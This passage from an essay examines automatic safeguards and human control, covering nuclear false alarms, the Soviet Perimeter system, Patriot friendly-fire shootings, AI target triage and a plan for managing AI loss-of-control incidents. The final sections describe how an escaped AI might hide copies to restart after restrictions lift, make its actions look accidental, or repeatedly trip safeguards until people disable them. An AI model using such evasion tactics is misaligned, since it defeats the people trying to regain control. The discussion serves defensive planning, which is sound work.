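They could also require practice. The Iberian panel wants power companies to test every three years whether their plants can restart a dead grid, and a hospital could practice working for a day without its AI. Otherwise staff may forget how to manage without it, and each year of dependence will make shutting it down more dangerous. A company might then keep a suspect model running because stopping it would be riskier.

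#### Who sets the threshold?

Under the threshold rule, a decision-maker should act once the probability of a real threat exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), but the rule doesn't specify whose losses to count. Suppose an AI company would lose 1 from a needless shutdown and 9 from a missed escape, and other people would lose 90 from the escape. The company would wait until an escape was 10% likely if it counted only its own losses, but it should act at 1% if it counts everyone's.

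A company can also be biased toward shutting its model down. If a needless shutdown did 1 unit of harm to the company but 50 to the hospitals using the model, a company worried about its reputation might stop it much too readily. Owners of Spanish power plants were in a similar position, since disconnecting early protected their own equipment while everyone shared the risk to the grid.

This is a reason for someone outside the company to approve the threshold, but a regulator who has never seen the system's alerts could easily choose a bad number. A workable compromise would be for the company to propose a threshold and independent inspectors to test it against past alerts, including the false ones. The inspectors would need access to the record of those alerts. Reuters reported that OpenAI's letter to Congress did not include a log of the July intrusion, and Representative Greg Casar objected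 that the company was not taking such incidents seriously enough. There may be good security reasons not to publish such a log, but an inspector could still read it in confidence.

Setting the threshold also requires controlling who can change it or switch the monitor off. A team with a deadline will be tempted to silence an alarm that keeps interrupting its work, and sometimes the alarm will be faulty. As with the reactor's single bypass key, a company could let staff disable only one monitor at a time, for a recorded reason, while the others keep running.

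## Automatic responses against an opponent

The automatic safeguards in reactors, power grids and aircraft protect against faults and accidents, where nobody is trying to fool them. An enemy, a thief or a hostile AI system can study a safeguard and then imitate its trigger, stay just below the level that activates it, or set it off on purpose.

Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2021), he writes that everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but a military system has an enemy who wants it to fail. The enemy can break into the system, send it false data, or exploit its predictable reactions, a tactic Scharre calls behavioural hacking. In 2015 American prosecutors accused a London trader of using fast trading programs to manipulate the market. A regulator said his conduct was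 partly responsible for the imbalance of orders behind the 2010 flash crash, though other researchers think several causes combined.

People are easy to deceive too, but a soldier who heard a radio order to attack friendly troops would probably suspect a trick. Copies of one program have the same faults, so a trick that works on one will probably work on all.

### Flash war

Scharre also worries that two automatic systems fighting each other could cause what he calls a "flash war", in which they react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before anyone can intervene.

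Suppose country A programs its drones to answer any attack with an attack 1.5 times as large, and country B programs its drones to answer with an attack 0.6 times as large. Each round, in which both countries respond once, multiplies the size of the attacks by 0.9, so the fighting dies out. If B's engineers raise their figure to 0.7, each round multiplies the attacks by 1.05. At two seconds a round, the attacks would be about 1,500 times as large after five minutes, if the weapons lasted that long. Neither country could discover this by testing its own program, because the result also depends on a number that the other keeps secret.

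Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone, but battlefields have no such circuit breakers, as Scharre pointed out in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018). Each country can still limit its own machines. If A never answered with more than it received, the fighting in the example would die out whenever B's figure was below 1. The disadvantage is that B would know in advance how limited A's retaliation would be.

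Competition makes such limits hard to keep. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre quoted Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who had asked how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. A country might take people out of the decision only because it feared its enemy would do so first.

No flash war has happened yet, and the danger is a plausible inference from financial markets. Armed forces have had automatic air defences since at least the 1980s but have rarely used them in their automatic modes. Scharre thinks fighting at machine speed along a whole front is several decades away.

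### Three false alarms of nuclear attack

Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet computers several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. People checked the reports and dismissed them.

| Date | What the computers reported | What people checked | What happened in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200 | Other warning systems, which had detected no launches | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
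| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 | Satellites and radars, which had detected no launches | Bomber crews started their engines |
| 26 September 1983 | 5 American missiles | Ground radars, which had detected nothing | No known military action |

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reconstructs the American cases. In November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow fed into the live display at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. The same false attack appeared on screens at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, so the matching displays at the three headquarters were not independent evidence of an attack.

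William Odom, a military assistant, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to warn him of missile launches. Brzezinski asked Odom to confirm the launches before Brzezinski called the president. Odom called back to say that the reported number of missiles had risen to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. This account comes from Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, who heard it from Brzezinski. The alert lasted about six minutes, and Brzezinski knew that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

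In June 1980 a NORAD computer was sending routine messages that "000" missiles were on their way when a faulty chip apparently changed some of the zeros to twos. The fault came back on 6 June. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officials dealt with it that time without calling a conference to assess the threat, though some bomber crews again started their engines.

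In a memo published by Time, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the automated parts of the system might mislead people again, but that human safeguards left "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. His evidence was much weaker than his claim. Officials had correctly dismissed four false alarms in seven months, including a minor one in May. At 95% confidence, four successes out of four are compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. A State Department adviser wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence", so officials had probably dismissed others correctly too, but he was also disturbed by how complacently people handled them.

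The checks also worked partly because the satellites and radars detected no missiles. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that a false alarm during a Soviet missile test could have been much more dangerous. On 14 March 1980 the United States detected real launches from a site in the Kurile Islands, north of Japan. One missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). If the chip had failed that evening, the sensors would have shown real missile launches.

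An opponent also sees what people do while they check a warning. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might notice an American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only say he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, but to the other side it may look like preparation for an attack.

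#### What Stanislav Petrov's case proves

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. It was a false alarm caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. Soviet doctrine required Petrov to report the attack to headquarters, but he distrusted the new system and thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar operators, who saw nothing. According to Scharre, Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he felt that such an attack made no sense, and he reported a malfunction.

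Petrov's case shows that a person may use knowledge that nobody put into the machine, but not that he prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch anything, and his superiors might have checked with the radar operators themselves. Relations with the United States were very tense that autumn, so the danger was real, but CNAS accepts that we can only guess what would have happened if he had reported an attack.

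One success also does not show that people judge such warnings better than programs do. A program that required radar to confirm the satellite warning would have dismissed this alarm too. Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles would have been disastrously wrong if the Americans had opened with a small strike on Soviet command centres.

His decision to call the warning a malfunction is also hard to justify by the threshold rule unless he had reason to fear that headquarters would overreact. If the odds really were 50/50 and headquarters would have checked the warning carefully, he should have passed it on with his doubts. If he did have reason to fear an overreaction, human judgement contributed to the danger as well as helping to prevent it.

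Scharre thinks an automatic system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that today's language models seem able to consider the context and the stakes. One of them might well recognize that a five-missile attack made little sense. But the same model would be in use every night, so an enemy who learned that it dismissed small attacks could plan one.

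### The Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them and destroy their communications before they could order retaliation. In the 1980s their engineers built a system called Perimeter to make sure that somebody still could. According to the National Security Archive, it worked in three steps:

1. The system checked for certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders.
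2. If the conditions held, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch special command rockets.
3. The rockets transmitted launch orders to nuclear missiles in their silos.

Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but did not build it. Much of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and engineers, and it is uncertain how free the officers in the bunker would have been to refuse. Bruce Blair, who wrote the timeline of a nuclear launch, was uneasy that the system relied on so few people and so much automation to launch the missiles.

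Perimeter's present state is also unclear. Russian documents that could settle the question remain secret. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper that the system still existed and was on duty, but he had an obvious reason to want enemies to believe him.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, thought the system made accidental war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Perimeter also required nuclear explosions before retaliating, and these are much harder to fake than a signal on a screen. The argument is good, but it depends on how well the system could distinguish war from an accident. A single explosion at a weapons depot, together with a communications failure, might look like the start of an attack. The Soviet government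 also kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have deterred an American attack at the time.

#### A proposal for an American version

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear strategy, argued that the United States might need a system similar to Perimeter. They thought faster missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, and that modernising the existing communications would not solve this. They suggested an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses decided in advance and direct the nuclear forces. This seems to go further than Perimeter, because the AI would have to act quickly on warnings instead of waiting for explosions.

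Luke O'Brien replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that the United States should not pursue a dead hand. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly supported military uses of AI, also rejected the idea, saying that nuclear command was the one area where he hesitated about using AI.

The false alarms show that such a system would need the right source of data. In November 1979, an AI that read NORAD's display would have reported 2,200 missiles, while one that read the satellites and radars directly would have reported none. Engineers could choose the second design, but an enemy could try to fool it. Engineers could also train and test it only on exercises, simulations and false alarms, not on a real nuclear attack.

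Lowther and McGiffin's concern is still serious if an enemy could destroy the president, the lawful successors and every means of sending an order. Supporters and opponents of launching on warning also disagree about whether an enemy could do this.

#### What nuclear states have promised

In its *Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not join either statement.

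None of these promises provides for inspections or specifies how much the human has to do. Perimeter, as former Soviet officers described it, would meet a simple requirement for human control, because a few officers had to launch the command rockets. A system in which an AI prepared the warning, recommended the response and left the president a minute to agree would also meet it.

### People with seconds to approve

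#### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several faults combined. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself to friendly radars had failed, probably without warning its crew. The Patriot crew lacked one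 set of identification codes. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio.

The operators had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

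In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, describes what happened after the first shooting. Commanders kept the launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before any launch. On 2 April, radio interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. The officer either did not know or did not remember that ending the standby amounted to an order to fire.

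Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He wrote that officials claim to meet the requirement for human control even if it means little more than a "warm body" at the console. He had warned the Army about such problems in 1992. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military develops and buys software. Both explanations fit the Tornado case, because the programmed criteria were too broad and the crew had learned not to question them.

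The operators failed to prevent either shooting, but human control still helped, because people could stop the Patriots afterwards. A fully autonomous system might have kept firing at friendly aircraft. The day after the Tornado was lost, friendly forces came close to a small flash war when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it.

After the F-18 shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without permission, even in self-defence. The crews shot down no more friendly aircraft, but waiting for permission would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley thinks the crews were lucky that no more missiles came.

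#### When AI chooses the options

The Patriot operators could at least see evidence that might have changed their minds. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, worries about a different problem, in which AI systems search through images and signals and show a commander only the most promising target. The commander can reject that target but can't choose one the system left out, and being more sceptical of the recommendation would not reveal the missing options.

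Suppose an AI examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers, and flags 15 of the launchers along with five buses it has mistaken for launchers. A perfect human reviewer who sees only the flagged vehicles could remove all five buses, but would never learn about the other five launchers. Requiring human approval of what the AI flags can therefore prevent false alarms, but it can't catch launchers the AI missed.

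An opponent can make the problem worse by learning what the system looks for. Talbert took part in a training exercise in which a man lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and slipped out of a hotel. The AI gave low priority to the camera that showed him. An analyst later recognised his uneven walk in the video, but went back to look only after another sensor suggested that he had left. Talbert also cites reports of Chinese exercises in which decoys drew one side's strikes away from real targets, and that side lost about half its forces. He largely accepts that these are anecdotes, but hiding from a known search method is an old tactic.

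Talbert suggests that one person should find a target and another should approve the strike, that the AI's confidence score should stay hidden until the reviewer has made a first judgement, and that the reviewer should give a reason in one sentence. He also wants military rules to require AI systems to show competing explanations and alternative targets. That last change is the most important, because the others still leave people judging a list the AI has made. All these changes take time and staff, and he would relax some of them in missile defence.

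#### Are five seconds enough?

Jacqueline Viteznik proposes a simpler rule in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. At least five seconds would have to pass between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule when necessary, and it would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets or shells.

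Her figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control from self-driving cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form a basic picture of what was happening. Their understanding improved with more time, up to about seven seconds. She also cites research in which soldiers identified targets less well when information about positions arrived ten seconds late. That is weak evidence for an upper limit, because a reviewer who waits ten seconds can still watch an up-to-date screen.

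Five seconds may be enough to notice that something is wrong, but it is rarely enough to find out what. A driver who looks up can see the road and has years of experience with roads, whereas somebody approving an attack may have to ask whether a radio signal came from the vehicle in the picture, and the answer may not be on the screen. The Tornado case also casts doubt on whether five seconds would help. Viteznik writes that the operator had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry, which had the crew's statements and the aircraft's data recorder, found that the crew had about a minute. They still made the wrong decision, because they lacked information and had learned to trust the computer. Viteznik accepts that the case does not prove five seconds would have helped.

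The rule might be more useful as a rate limit. If each reviewer had to consider one recommendation at a time for at least five seconds, nobody could approve more than 12 a minute, however many the AI produced. Commanders who wanted more attacks would need more reviewers. But five seconds might become the normal time for a decision instead of the minimum.

Armies could test whether human reviewers catch a computer's targeting errors by adding false targets to exercises. If reviewers approved attacks on 90 out of 100 friendly aircraft that the computer had labelled as hostile, their approval would be a very weak safeguard, however long they took. The test would also show which decisions need more time and which need better information.

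### Gruetzemacher's plan for AI that people no longer control

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies the difference between accidents and opponents to catastrophic cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. In an accidental case, control breaks down without any AI intending it, as when many AI systems react to one another too quickly for people to supervise. In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately works against human control.

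For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which automatically separate systems that are reacting to one another and are easy to reset once people have found the fault. For adversaries he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. His three classes of response show how severe these steps could become.

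| Class | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches at one company or data centre | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns across a country and division of its networks | Cutting off networks and computing power |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries at once | Shutting down electricity and industrial production |

Adversaries need different treatment because they can adapt. An AI that expected a shutdown might hide copies of itself on people's phones and computers, with a program to restart it when the news reported that the restrictions were ending. Gruetzemacher therefore wants people to eliminate the threat before they restore normal service. A circuit breaker that reset itself after 15 minutes would give such an AI another chance.

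#### When nobody knows which kind it is

Gruetzemacher accepts that he has not explained how people would tell the two kinds apart. This is a serious gap, because the two may look the same at first. He notes that AI systems spread through many kinds of infrastructure could behave like an adversary without having any strategy. An adversarial AI would also have a reason to make its actions look like an accident.

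OpenAI's staff in effect treated the alert of 5 July 2026 as an accident with a simple fix, and the tests resumed two days later, before the break-in at Hugging Face. The case shows the danger of resetting too soon, though the harm was far below the level Gruetzemacher has in mind.

A better approach would be to make the first stop automatic and require people to authorise the restart. The stop protects against both kinds of incident, so nobody has to know which kind it is until later. Suppose keeping an internal test offline for a day causes a loss of 2, and restarting an adversarial system too early causes a loss of 100. Under the threshold rule, the test should stay offline if the chance of an adversary is above about 2%. If the system supports hospitals and a day offline causes a loss of 40, the threshold rises to 29%. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode",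 which would help most with systems like the one supporting hospitals.

This approach would also correct a weakness in his division. He describes a short period in which a capable AI has escaped but has not yet built up backup copies and equipment. It would be easiest to stop then, but his plan for adversaries requires authorisation. If its copies doubled every six hours, a day spent finding the right official would leave 16 times as many to remove. Governments could delegate small, reversible steps in advance, such as disconnecting one data centre, and reserve larger ones for officials. An adversary might repeatedly trigger even the small steps to make people disable them, so somebody would have to investigate each activation.

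#### Shutting down the power automatically

Gruetzemacher would not normally automate the Class 2 measures, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. He wants extremely reliable verification and approval at the highest political level. But he allows for automatic triggers with extreme thresholds if an AI has already made people unable to respond effectively. He also suggests that operators might need standing orders to shut systems down if they can't reach anyone in charge.

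That exception has the same logic as Perimeter and the same weakness as Eisenhower's instructions to the Atlantic commander, under which silence counted as evidence of an attack. An opponent who knew about the standing orders might also cut communications to make people shut down their own electricity.

Comparing expected losses doesn't settle whether to have such a trigger. Suppose it would go off by mistake once in 1,000 years and kill 100 million people, an average of 100,000 deaths a year. It would still save lives on average if it reduced the yearly risk of human extinction by more than about 1 in 80,000. Nobody can estimate either the false alarm rate or the reduction in risk nearly that well. Backup supplies of food and power would make a mistaken shutdown less deadly and would also help in other disasters, so governments could begin with those.
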